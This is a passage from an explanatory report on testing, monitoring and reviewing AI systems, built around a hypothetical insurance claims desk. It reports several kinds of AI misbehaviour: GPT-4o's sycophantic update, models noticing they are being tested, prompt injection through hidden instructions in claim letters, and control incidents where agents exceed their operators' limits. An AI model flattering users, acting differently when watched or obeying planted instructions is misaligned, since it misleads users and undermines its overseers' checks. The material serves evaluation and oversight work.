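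Serious errors are rarer and need a different calculation. Suppose the insurer checks 300 independent claims and finds no recommendation that relies on an invented policy clause. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of finding no failures is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. That chance drops to 5 per cent when p is about 1 per cent, so the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is about 1 per cent. In general, if n cases produce no failures, the bound is roughly 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

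An insurer with 200,000 claims a year could therefore find none of these errors in its test and still have as many as 2,000 a year. The real number may be far lower, but the test cannot show that. To bring the bound down to 0.1 per cent, the insurer would need 3,000 cases with no errors, which would take an adjuster 1,000 hours to check at twenty minutes each. A single failure among the original 300 would raise the bound to about 1.6 per cent.

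This assumes that the test claims resemble those the system will receive in use, and that the grader catches every failure. If the grader misses half the invented clauses, the bound doubles to 2 per cent.

### Running one claim many times

Running the same letters again costs almost nothing if an AI grader marks the results, but it only provides more data about those letters. Five hundred runs of the bicycle letter would establish quite precisely how Version B treats that letter, but not how it treats letters about burst pipes.

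The mathematics separates two kinds of variation. Claims differ in difficulty, so each has its own success rate, and these rates have a variance B. Results also vary between runs of the same claim, with an average variance W. For n claims with k runs each,

SE² = B/n + W/(nk)

More runs shrink only the second term. If the overall success rate is 92 per cent, B and W add up to 0.92 × 0.08 = 0.0736. Suppose that B is 0.05 and W is 0.0236:

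| Different claims | Runs of each | Outputs to grade | 95% margin, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1 | 500 | 2.4 |
| 50 | 10 | 500 | 6.3 |
| 50 | 1,000 | 50,000 | 6.2 |
| 500 | 10 | 5,000 | 2.0 |

An analyst who treated the 500 outputs in the second row as independent cases would report a margin of error of 2.4 points instead of the correct 6.3.

NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026) builds on the same distinction by separating benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the particular questions in a test, from generalised accuracy, which is performance across the wider population of similar questions. Some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy. The insurer usually wants to know generalised accuracy, since it has already decided the claims in its test set.

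Repeated runs can show whether failures are random or systematic. Suppose Version B has a 95 per cent chance of making a good recommendation on every claim, independently on each run. It will get all eight runs of a claim right only about 66 per cent of the time (0.95⁸ ≈ 0.66). Another system might always be right on 95 per cent of claims and always wrong on the rest, so it would get all eight runs right on 95 per cent of claims. A test with one run per claim would give both systems about the same score.

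NIST found a case of this in its own data. The models it tested averaged roughly 83 per cent on two kinds of task, reading simple tables and spotting invalid logic. They tended to get each table question consistently right or consistently wrong, while on the logic questions more of the variation was between runs.

Researchers at Princeton ran 14 models five times per task. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) argues that how people use a system should depend on whether its failures are predictable, because an organisation can work around failures on a fixed, identifiable set of tasks but not failures that strike unpredictably. This is too pessimistic for some uses. If errors are independent and the decision is only whether to pay or refuse, the insurer could run each claim three times and take the majority answer, which would raise accuracy from 95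 per cent to about 99.3 per cent. Voting would not help with a system that is always wrong about sheds. The Princeton argument is stronger for agents that act as they go, because running one three times could make three bank transfers before anyone compared the results.

The same researchers found that accuracy rose steadily among models released between early 2024 and late 2025, while reliability, in which they include consistency between runs, improved only marginally. Newer models may do better, but the insurer shouldn't infer consistency from a higher accuracy score.

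### A release decision, step by step

Software teams often automate part of the decision to release a new version with a quality gate, a set of checks that a build (a candidate version) must pass. Maiorano (2026), in *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate*, describes one for a marketing assistant in which eight specialised agents, running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, jointly handled each query.

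The process starts with a bank of test questions. Some came from the company's own staff using the assistant, some from earlier failures, and others were deliberate traps, such as questions about features that do not exist or attempts to extract a password. Each time a developer merged new code, the software put the questions to the new build, recorded the answers and the steps behind them, and computed five measures:

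| Measure | Needed for release | What counts |
|---|---|---|
| Task success | At least 80% | The answer has substance and triggers no listed fault |
| Context preservation | At least 90% | A follow-up question keeps the thread of the research |
| Response time | Under 15 seconds | The time within which 95% of answers arrive |
| Safety | At least 95% | The build resists hostile or out-of-bounds requests |
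| Evidence coverage | At least 80% | An answer that needed a source shows one |

A build that met all five thresholds went forward. If any measure fell below 70 per cent of its target, for instance below 56 per cent for evidence coverage, the gate rejected the build. A narrower miss put the build on hold until an engineer had looked at it.

Over four weeks and 38 runs, the gate promoted 36 builds and rejected 2. Both rejected builds scored 100 per cent on task success and 97 per cent on safety, but showed sources in only half the answers that needed them. They averaged about 87 across the four percentages in the table, so a gate that only required an overall score of 80 would have promoted them. Maiorano found that both builds would have passed without the evidence measure. They would also have passed ordinary tests of the code alone. A typical run took about seven minutes, so teams can run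 a gate like this on every change.

The record provides limited evidence. The two rejections were the first two runs, before any build had passed, so the gate never had to catch a good version getting worse. No build was put on hold. Success rates fell gradually as the bank grew from 59 questions to 133. Maiorano attributes this to harder questions but concedes that only a fixed set could confirm it. An insurer could avoid the problem by reporting results on a fixed set of old claims separately from results on new ones.

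The published procedure also runs each question once and compares the raw percentage with the threshold. A build with a 78 per cent chance of success on each of 133 questions is slightly below standard, but it has about a 28 per cent chance of getting the 107 successes it needs to pass. If a developer reruns the gate once after a failure, the chance of passing at least once rises to nearly half. A stricter gate would require 115 successes, which a build with a true rate of exactly 80 per cent would reach less than one time in twenty. However, the stricter gate would also reject some builds that are good enough.

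Maiorano then had two people judge 60 individual answers without seeing the gate's verdicts. They agreed with each other on 83 per cent of the answers. The first agreed with the gate on only 67 per cent and the second on 63 per cent, which was no better than chance (kappa was zero). Much of the gap arose because 16 of the 20 answers that failed the gate were too slow, which nobody can see from the text. More worryingly, an AI grader flagged 9 of the 40 answers that had passed, because they were cut off, described a feature that does not exist or avoided the question. Those faults matter most in judgement-like outputs, so a gate of this kind needs a content check as well.

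### What remains of conventional testing

Teams testing conventional software measure how much of a program their tests run. Statement coverage is the share of lines that ran, and branch coverage is the share of "if" conditions that the tests took both ways. Six claims are enough to cover every branch of the insurer's small rule. For Version B, a single letter about a shed might run every line of the code that calls the model, and the coverage tool would report 100 per cent after that one test.

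Ma and colleagues suggest that tests cover the range of meanings instead. A team could group letters by content and test every group, or it could list kinds of task, writing styles and levels of complexity and test the combinations. The insurer would then at least notice that it had forgotten burst pipes, though it still wouldn't know how many letters about them were enough. According to Huo and colleagues, there is no widely accepted standard for whether agent tests are adequate, and teams rely on judgement about their own projects.

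Regression suites, which rerun old tests after every edit to check that nothing has broken, need a similar change. They usually compare new outputs with stored ones. With Version B, harmless rewording would make nearly every comparison fail, and people would soon ignore the failures. The insurer can compare decisions, cited clauses and failure rates instead of exact text.

Conventional testing methods work as well as ever on the software around the model. Ma and colleagues list unit tests for code that parses formats and extracts fields, interface tests for messages between systems and retries after an error, integration tests for the whole chain, and stress tests for heavy traffic. A team can also replace the model with a stored reply while it tests the rest of the system. If the program that reads the recommendation should reject a payment above the policy limit, an engineer can feed it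 an excessive payment and get the same result every time.

The gate is conventional software too, so it needs its own tests. Maiorano's pseudocode, a simplified outline of the program, applies the same comparison to all five measures and treats a higher number as better. A gate that followed it literally would reject a build for answering in 8 seconds and promote one that took 20. The real gate evidently handled response times correctly, since it promoted a build that answered in just under 8 seconds. Anyone who copied the outline could catch the mistake with two unit tests, but not with statistics about the model.

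A team can also test the steps an agent takes. Huo and colleagues call the record of an agent's reasoning, actions and observations its trajectory, and note that many failures show up only there. For example, an agent might recommend the right payment without opening the policy. Ordinary code can check for this because the agent either opened the policy or didn't, but the usual testing tools offer little support for such checks.

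### When a good score misleads

A narrow margin of error protects the insurer only against sampling error, not against a test that differs from the system's actual work.

The Princeton researchers found that agents often handled real technical faults well, such as a service that failed to respond, but had trouble when someone reworded an instruction. If the insurer's staff write all 500 test letters in tidy office prose, the margin of error will be small, but the estimate will be wrong for the letters customers actually send. Real letters, with their misspellings and digressions, would make a better sample.

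A model may also have seen the test during training. If Version B trained on published rulings by an insurance ombudsman, a test built from those rulings would partly measure its memory. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of ten members including the United States, the European Union and Japan, recommends keeping questions or answers private in its *Best Practice* (2026). In July 2026 NIST launched a programme that tests models on data they cannot have seen, starting with models that interpret images, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. The insurer's own claim files are a natural private test set. But each time developers adjust the prompt to fix failures on those files, the next score on them becomes a less reliable guide to performance on new claims, so some files should stay sealed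 until the final check.

A test also needs construct validity, meaning that it measures the quality it is intended to measure. Maiorano's evidence measure checks for a sign that the answer cites something, but not whether the source supports the claim, and he acknowledges that a system could game it. The Network warns that once a team decides to automate its scoring, it tends to drift towards qualities that a machine can score easily. It advises evaluators to compare automatic scores with human judgements on a representative sample.

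Models can also sometimes detect that they are being tested, as the UK AI Security Institute reported of newer Claude models in October 2026. Good behaviour in a test is therefore weaker evidence of good behaviour in use.

### NIST's guidance on evaluation

NIST has begun to set out how to do this kind of testing, but much of the guidance is still in draft and none of it binds the insurer. The work comes largely from NIST's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), formerly the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

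The most relevant document is NIST AI 800-2, on automated benchmark evaluations of language models. NIST announced it as an initial public draft in January 2026, in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, and invited comments until 31 March. In July, the Network's guidance still referred readers to that draft. The draft covers three stages of evaluation: setting objectives and choosing tests, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. According to ExecutiveGov, NIST asks evaluators in the draft to report standard errors or confidence intervals and to qualify their claims, and warns that a model with internet access may find the answers online.

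The draft recognises both sources of variation in the formula above, the sampling of outputs and the choice of test items. It treats the number of runs per item mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. Researchers at Princeton University objected that repeated runs should be a basic requirement, because a single run cannot reveal inconsistency. They also asked NIST to recommend reporting the worst failures alongside the average. An insurer would have reason to want both, since a plain accuracy score counts a misplaced date and a wrongly refused house-fire claim as one error each.

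NIST AI 800-3, a statistical report published in February 2026, distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalised accuracy. It recommends considering a generalised linear mixed model, a form of regression that estimates the difficulty of each question and the ability of each system. On data from 22 AI models, this method often gave narrower margins of error than simple averaging, but it requires more assumptions about the data. It can also flag questions with unusual response patterns, which sometimes turn out to have a wrong answer key.

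Two later drafts look beyond benchmarks to the effects of AI systems. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) proposes a four-stage method for designing an assessment around an organisation's own goals, with comments closing on 6 October. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) covers uplift, the improvement in what people can do with an AI system's help. It opened for comment on 24 November, with a deadline of 22 February 2027. For an insurer whose adjusters will read Version B's recommendations before deciding, uplift may be more useful to measure than the model's score alone.

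## Controlling changes and watching the system in use

A test result applies to the version tested. Once the claims desk is running, the insurer has to control who can change it, notice when its behaviour changes anyway, and be able to stop it.

Controlling changes to Version A, the rule engine, is routine. An engineer edits one line to correct "under $5,000" to "up to $5,000". Version-control software stores the old line beside the new one, with the author's name and the date. A colleague reads and approves the edit, a regression suite checks that the other rules still work, and the release gets a new number, say 4.2. If 4.2 causes trouble, the insurer can restore the old behaviour by reinstalling 4.1, which engineers call a rollback. People still make mistakes, as the FDA's recall figures showed, but the colleague can work out from the two lines that the edit changes the result only for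 claims of exactly $5,000.

### What needs a version number

Suppose a manager adds "Keep your reasons short" to Version B's prompt. Nobody can tell from reading the sentence which recommendations will change. The model may only write shorter letters, or it may also stop asking claimants about the lock. If the whole department can edit the prompt on a settings page, the manager may be able to make the change without a review, a test or a copy of the old wording.

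The model can also change without any edit by the insurer. A supplier may put a newer model behind the same product name, and the insurer's own files won't show the change. Many suppliers let customers stay on a specific dated version, but they eventually retire old versions, and then the insurer can no longer roll back to them.

The insurer therefore needs to number the whole combination that produces a recommendation:

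| Part | What to record | A change that could alter recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The supplier's dated version | The supplier moves the product name to a newer model |
| Prompt | The full text, with any examples | A manager asks for shorter reasons |
| Retrieved documents | The edition of the policy wording and guidance | Someone uploads new wording without the old exclusions |
| Tools | The version of each program the model can call | The policy lookup starts returning lapsed policies |
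| Settings | Temperature, reasoning effort, length limits | The supplier lowers the default reasoning effort |

Changing any row creates a new version of the desk, which has to pass the release tests again. A rollback has to restore all five parts together. If the insurer restores March's prompt but keeps May's model, it may be running a combination it never tested.

Drift can make test results unreliable even when all five parts stay the same. After a storm, the desk may receive hundreds of letters about fallen trees, although the test set contained only three. Claimants may start using chatbots to write their letters, so that a weak claim reads as well as a strong one. No version number changes in either case, so the insurer will notice only if it monitors the desk's inputs and outputs.

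### An update that users liked

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and finished the next day. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, confirmed their doubts, and encouraged anger and impulsive actions. By Sunday the 27th, OpenAI could see the problem. That night it changed the system prompt (standing instructions the model receives with every conversation), and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

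OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update got through review. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial individually. Training makes a model more likely to produce responses that score well on a weighted mix of reward signals. One change added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

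The update did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations and in an A/B test, in which a company gives a new version to a small share of users and compares their reactions with everyone else's. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they had no score to weigh against the good results. OpenAI released the update anyway, and later called this the wrong decision.

OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, discourages sycophancy, but none of the release tests tracked sycophancy. The A/B test measured whether people liked the answers, and people often like flattery. An insurer could make the same mistake. If a new version of the desk were more likely to accept whatever claimants wrote about their sheds, claimants would be pleased and complaints would fall, and the insurer might not notice the problem until it looked at its payments.

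OpenAI promised to add sycophancy to its release tests and to let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when the metrics look good. It also promised to announce subtle updates, because its release notes for this update had given too little detail. Customers who depend on a supplier's model need such notices to know when to retest.

### Faults that looked like ordinary variation

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes a failure in the software that runs the model. On 5 August 2025, a routing error began sending about 0.8 per cent of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers meant for much longer texts. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic increased that share, which reached 16 per cent in the worst hour. Follow-up requests tended to return to the same server, so some users had a run of poor answers while others noticed nothing.

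Two more faults appeared in late August. One was a bad configuration that occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The other came from a compiler, a program that translates code into machine instructions, and could make the software discard the most likely next token. An earlier workaround had hidden this fault until engineers removed the workaround, believing they had fixed the underlying cause.

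Anthropic's evaluations didn't detect the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Early complaints looked like the usual variation in feedback, and privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with the traffic change. Anthropic said it would start running quality evaluations continuously on its live systems.

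A fault like this is hard to detect from the overall failure rate. Suppose Version B normally fails on 8 per cent of claims, and a routing error spoils every recommendation for 0.8 per cent of them. The overall rate rises only to about 8.7 per cent. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that rise, the insurer would need to grade more than 20,000 claims from before the error and as many from after it. Grading a few dozen outputs from the faulty servers alone would be enough to detect the fault, so it helps to test each route separately.

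In spring 2026, Anthropic had a second episode, this time in the product built around its models. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces complaints about Claude Code, its programming tool, to three changes:

- On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium to shorten waiting times. It reversed this on 7 April after users objected.
- On 26 March, it released code that should have cleared the model's old reasoning once when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. A bug cleared it on every later turn as well, so the model lost track of why it had done things. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April.
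- On 16 April, it added an instruction to the system prompt that limited most final replies to 100 words and the text between tool calls to 25. Weeks of testing had shown no harm. Engineers then removed prompt lines one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3 per cent drop. They withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

The March bug was an ordinary programming error that got past human and automated code review, unit tests and end-to-end tests. It made the tool forgetful but didn't crash it, so it triggered no alarm. Anthropic later had two models review the faulty code, with related code for context. Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug, but Opus 4.6 did not. Anthropic now runs a broad set of evaluations on every change to Claude Code's system prompt.

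Customers can sometimes find such changes themselves. InfoQ (2026) describes an audit by Stella Laurenzo, who analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files and found that the tool had shifted from researching a problem first to editing code first. Anthropic's account does not confirm everything she reported, but it describes similar symptoms. Other customers could only complain, and several said they had cancelled their subscriptions, according to Fortune (2026).

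The 2025 faults affected customers who called Anthropic's models directly through its API, the interface for other companies' programs, but the 2026 faults did not. An insurer that builds its own desk on an API controls its prompt and settings but still depends on the supplier's servers. Anthropic and OpenAI were both explaining their own failures, and outsiders can't check most of the causes they give. Their accounts are still useful because they include embarrassing details, such as OpenAI's decision to override the testers' doubts.

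### Monitoring the claims desk

Suppose Version B handles 4,000 claims a week. The insurer could start by drawing 200 recommendations at random each week and having adjusters grade them against the rubric. At twenty minutes each, this takes about 67 hours a week. The sample has to be random because the insurer can't reliably estimate how often the desk fails from cases that staff found odd.

The insurer can then compare each week's failure rate with control limits, a method from factory quality control. If p is the usual failure rate and n is the number of outputs in the sample, the usual limits are

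p ± 3√(p(1 − p)/n)

With p at 8 per cent and n at 200, the limits are about 2.2 and 13.8 per cent, so 28 or more failures in a week call for an investigation. If nothing had changed, chance alone would produce that many only about once in seven years. A very low count is also worth checking, because the graders may have become careless.

If the true failure rate doubled to 16 per cent, the first week's sample would cross the upper limit about four times in five. If it rose to 11 per cent, a weekly sample would cross the limit only about one week in nine. A second rule, such as flagging eight weeks in a row above the usual rate, would help detect slower changes.

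Neither rule works for rare, serious errors. Suppose 40 of the week's 4,000 claims are for house fires, and Version B wrongly refuses two of them. These errors raise the failure rate by only 0.05 percentage points, far too little to notice. A random sample of 200 claims will include at least one of the two refusals in about one week out of ten. Over a quarter, the sample has roughly a one-in-four chance of missing all 26 households wrongly refused payment. Checking all 40 fire claims would take about 13 hours a week, and an adjuster would see both wrongful refusals in the first week. The insurer should leave those results out of the overall failure rate so that it still describes a typical claim.

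Complaints are a third source. In the Anthropic cases, users noticed the problems before the company's tests detected them. But people rarely complain about being overpaid, and a claimant may not know that a refusal was wrong. The insurer should record the desk's version number with each complaint to see whether complaints rise after a change. In 2025, Anthropic had no clear way to connect complaints to its changes.

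The insurer should also decide in advance what will trigger a retest. Triggers should include a change to any of the five parts, a notice from the supplier, a crossed control limit, a rise in complaints and the launch of a new insurance product. The insurer can also run a fixed set of old claims through the live desk every night, which might reveal an update that the supplier didn't announce.

Finally, someone needs the authority to suspend the desk, either entirely or for one kind of claim, and the insurer needs another way to handle the work. If it cannot roll back, its adjusters will have to take over. Even at twenty minutes a claim, 4,000 claims a week would occupy about 35 of them full time. An insurer that has let those adjusters go will find it very hard to suspend the desk, even if its procedures allow it.

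There is little official guidance on how to choose sample sizes or limits for systems like this. *Challenges to the monitoring of deployed AI systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a NIST report based on workshops and a literature review, records practitioners' repeated calls for guidance on monitoring methods. RadarFirst's *Why AI Incident Management Must Evolve* lists the report's categories as functionality, operations, human factors, security, compliance and large-scale impacts. The routine above mainly covers functionality.

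### What NIST's proof proves

NIST has also argued for continuous monitoring on mathematical grounds. On 9 June 2026, it announced a proof that no finite set of guardrails is robust against all adversarial prompts, which are inputs written to make a system break its rules. At the claims desk, an adversarial prompt could be a letter with a hidden instruction to approve payment. The proof, by NIST scientist Vassilev (2026) in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, adapts Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which showed that no finite set of mathematical rules can prove every mathematical truth.

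Vassilev models guardrails as a checker, C(T, p), which returns 1 only if a statement T is true and p is a proof of it that the checker can verify. In the first version of the theorem, he assumes that prompts can have any length and that computing power is unlimited. He shows that a policy has infinitely many prompts to block, because an attacker can always lengthen a blocked prompt by adding harmless text. The theorem is that for every checker there is a true statement T that it can never confirm, meaning that C(T, p) ≠ 1 for every p.

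The proof follows a 1974 argument by the mathematician Gregory Chaitin. It concerns the statement "every program that outputs x is longer than n bits", where x is a prompt. Only finitely many programs have n bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt, so the statement is true of infinitely many prompts. We can write a program that searches through prompts and proofs until the checker confirms the statement for some x, and then outputs that x. The program has to contain n, which takes about log₂ n bits, and the rest has a fixed length, so for a large enough n the whole program is shorter than n bits. If it finished, it would output a prompt that, according to a verified proof, no program that short can output. So the search never ends, and the checker never confirms any of these true statements.

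The statements that escape the checker are about how long a program must be to produce a prompt, but a guardrail has to decide whether the prompt is acceptable. Vassilev's conclusion that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy therefore doesn't follow. For example, a guardrail that blocks every prompt is finite and the theorem holds for it, yet no prompt evades it. The proof also searches through the unacceptable prompts up to each length, which assumes a way of telling which ones they are. Searching all prompts instead could fix this, but the theorem would still be about program length.

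A further theorem covers real systems, which limit the length of a prompt. This makes the number of possible prompts finite, so a list of the right verdict for each one could exist in principle. Vassilev notes that there aren't enough resources on Earth to test them all, so nobody could build the list. Calling this a practical obstacle is a much weaker claim than calling it a logical limit.

NIST's claim becomes plausible if we also assume that a useful system has to accept open-ended language, in which people can always find new ways to disguise a request. Vassilev argues for this assumption and cites research in which prompt attacks on AI agents nearly always succeeded. That evidence supports NIST's recommendations better than the theorem does. NIST recommends constant red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses), continuous updates to the guardrails, and preparation to limit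 damage and recover quickly.

If every finite set of guardrails had a gap, the updated set would have one too. Updating is still worthwhile because each repair makes the next attack harder. Vassilev writes that prompts that beat the old policy may fail against the new one, and that updating a policy with newly discovered prompts "may be effective". The idea that some attack will succeed is a more direct reason to prepare for a breach than to update the guardrails, and the insurer can prepare partly in ordinary code, by capping what Version B can pay. This argument concerns only deliberate attacks. The OpenAI and Anthropic cases are better reasons to monitor for drift, supplier updates or an accidental misjudgement about a shed.

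Pérez-Acle (2026) proves in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* that no procedure for checking code can approve every program that will never take a forbidden action without also approving some unsafe ones. Some programs take the forbidden action only after finishing a calculation, and no general method can tell whether an arbitrary calculation will finish. This is a worst-case result, and such programs were rare among the 2.2 million random ones that Pérez-Acle simulated. It applies equally to programs that people write, so it doesn't separate AI from conventional software. Watching a program run will eventually reveal any violation, but only if an observer can recognise it, which is easier for a forbidden payment than for a poor assessment of reasonable care.

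*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) concludes that a fixed system can be checked at one moment, but that no algorithm can show that the result still holds after the system changes itself. Version B doesn't rewrite itself, so the insurer can at least retest it after each change.

### Incidents without a crash

In conventional operations, an outage or a break-in usually prompts a formal response. NIST's glossary has several security definitions of an incident, which centre on the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information and systems. A badly reasoned refusal letter threatens none of these. The glossary also has an engineering definition, an "anomalous or unexpected event", which would cover almost anything.

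Companies have started to treat poor answers as incidents. In September 2025, Anthropic posted an incident report titled *Model output quality* on its public status page. Willison compared OpenAI's account of the sycophantic update to a good postmortem of an outage, except that the fault was in the model's personality. However, The Future Society (2026), reporting on an international meeting in Athens, found that definitions of AI incidents were inconsistent and that people detected incidents too late.

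NIST held a workshop on AI incident management in May 2026. In their slides for the workshop, *AI Incident Management*, Raunak and Cihon (2026) separate attacks on an AI system from harm that results from its use or failure. Their examples of malfunction include sycophancy and hallucination, in which a model states something false as fact. NIST published its report on the workshop, IR 8621, in November. According to NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), the report covers harm from misuse, malfunction and unintended actions, and lists an update of NIST's cybersecurity response guidelines as future work.

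In October 2026, NIST, the NSA (the US signals intelligence agency) and CISA (the US civilian cybersecurity agency) published a narrower definition in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*. The document defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the operator's limits or oversight. A near-miss is an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of such an incident. The document's ten voluntary practices cover preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting, and are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents.

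If Version B could make payments and sent one without authority, that could be a control incident. If it did so because of a hidden instruction in a claimant's letter, the agencies would count the action as instructed, and the insurer would treat it as an attack. A wrong refusal of the bicycle claim would be neither a control incident nor an attack, because the desk did its assigned job badly. If the refusal caused harm, it would fit better under malfunction in Raunak and Cihon's scheme.

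The insurer still has to set its own threshold for opening an incident. At a failure rate of 8 per cent, the desk produces about 320 substandard recommendations a week, too many to investigate each one as an incident. The insurer could open an incident when a single error does serious harm, when the failure rate crosses its limit, or when several errors appear to have the same cause. It could also log near-misses, such as a wrong refusal of a fire claim that an adjuster stopped before the letter went out. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) examines near-miss reporting, among other features, in its study of nine reporting systems in safety-critical industries.

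One refused bicycle claim would then be an ordinary complaint, but finding that Version B refuses every claim involving a shed would be an incident. Rolling back the desk would protect future claimants, but the insurer would also have to use its version records to find the claims that the faulty version had already handled, and decide them again.

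## What human review can and cannot catch

People at the insurer check Version A's code rather than each of its decisions. Once a colleague has checked the rule and the tests have passed, an adjuster reviewing every payment would only repeat a comparison of dates and sums that the program makes more reliably. Staff also handle the few claims the program sets aside, such as those with no policy number. Version B has no rule that anyone could approve in advance for all future letters, so the insurer will probably have a person review its recommendations before they reach claimants. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 deployed AI agent systems, 74 per cent of which relied mainly on human evaluation.

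*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) defines the usual terms. A human in the loop approves each decision before it takes effect, so an adjuster would sign every letter. A human on the loop monitors the system while it works and intervenes in exceptional cases. Under this arrangement, Version B would send the letters itself while an adjuster watched a list of its decisions and stopped any that looked wrong. This works only if the adjuster has time to stop them. The insurer can hold refusal letters until the evening to allow for that, but a payment can leave the bank within seconds, and the insurer may never recover it.

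### Trials with wrong advice

The main worry about human review is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence that should raise doubt. Qazi and colleagues tested for it in a randomised trial in the summer of 2025, reported in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. The trial involved 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. The recommendations were error-free for half the physicians and contained deliberate errors in three of the six cases for the other half.

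Reviewers scored each physician's diagnostic reasoning against a rubric without knowing which group the physician was in. The average score was 84.9 per cent with error-free advice and 73.3 per cent with flawed advice. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. The physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5 per cent of cases with error-free advice and 76.1 per cent with flawed advice. Using the advice was optional, but about 70 per cent of participants in each group used it, according to NEJM Clinician.

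These averages include the three cases in which both groups got sound advice, so the loss on the flawed cases was probably about twice as large. However, the trial had no group without AI, so some of the gap may come from missing good advice rather than following bad advice. A physician who spotted and ignored every error would still have lacked the help the other group received.

A study can separate the two by recording each person's own answer first. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) gave 46 dermatology physicians 16 multiple-choice questions each. After answering, the physicians saw an AI assistant's answer and the sources it cited, rated whether the sources supported it, and could change their own answer. Accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and replaced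 23 right ones with wrong ones.

In 48 decisions, the physician's first answer was right and the assistant's was wrong. The physicians kept their own answer in 31 (65 per cent). This is the closest measure in these studies of how often a reviewer catches an error, but it is generous because it excludes questions that the physician also got wrong at first and so had no basis for objecting to.

When physicians thought none of the sources the assistant cited supported its wrong answer, they kept their own right answer in 23 of 25 cases. When they thought at least one source did, they kept it in only 8 of 23. The numbers are small, and a physician who already found the wrong answer convincing may have rated its sources generously. Still, an adjuster is likely to face the same problem when Version B cites a real policy clause that doesn't quite apply.

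Some studies report much lower figures. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated whether the share of tumour cells in a tissue sample was above or below 25 per cent, and wrong AI advice overturned a correct judgement in 38 of 560 assessments, or 7 per cent. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), a randomised trial, accuracy fell after AI assistance in only 0.6 per cent of 5,264 observations. But both percentages include the cases in which the AI was right, so there was no AI error to catch. In the lung trial, the AI was wrong in only 120 observations, and the researchers found that in 12 of these a pathologist made the diagnosis worse by adopting the AI's error. That is 0.2 per cent of all observations but 10 per cent of those in which the AI was wrong. An insurer that wants to know how good its reviewers are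 needs the percentage for cases in which the AI was wrong.

Automation bias can occur without language models. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggested categories that they believed came from an AI product. The suggestions included no reasons. When a suggestion was wrong, the accuracy of the least experienced radiologists fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent, and that of the most experienced from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent.

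Some evidence from real clinics is also reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared notes by doctors with and without a chatbot's help, and a classifier could hardly tell them apart. The doctors evidently weren't copying the chatbot's text wholesale, but we can't infer much from this about whether they would have noticed a serious error in it.

Most of these experiments also include far more errors than a working system would make. Half the cases in the flawed group of the Qazi trial came with wrong advice, as did 12 of the last 40 mammograms. If Version B is wrong on 5 per cent of claims, an adjuster will see about 19 sound recommendations for every bad one, and she may well become less watchful than a physician who has just seen three odd diagnoses in an afternoon.

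### Whether the reviewer improves on the model

Reviewers can catch some errors but also spoil good outputs, so the net effect of review matters. The best baseline is the meta-analysis *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which pools 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. It reports the differences as Hedges' g, which is roughly the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the scores.

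Vaccaro and colleagues found that people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23). The combination did better than people alone when people outperformed the AI (g = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI outperformed people (g = −0.54). In one set of experiments, people identified birds correctly 81 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent, and the two together 90 per cent. When the task was to spot fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent, and the two together 69 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to overrule the AI.

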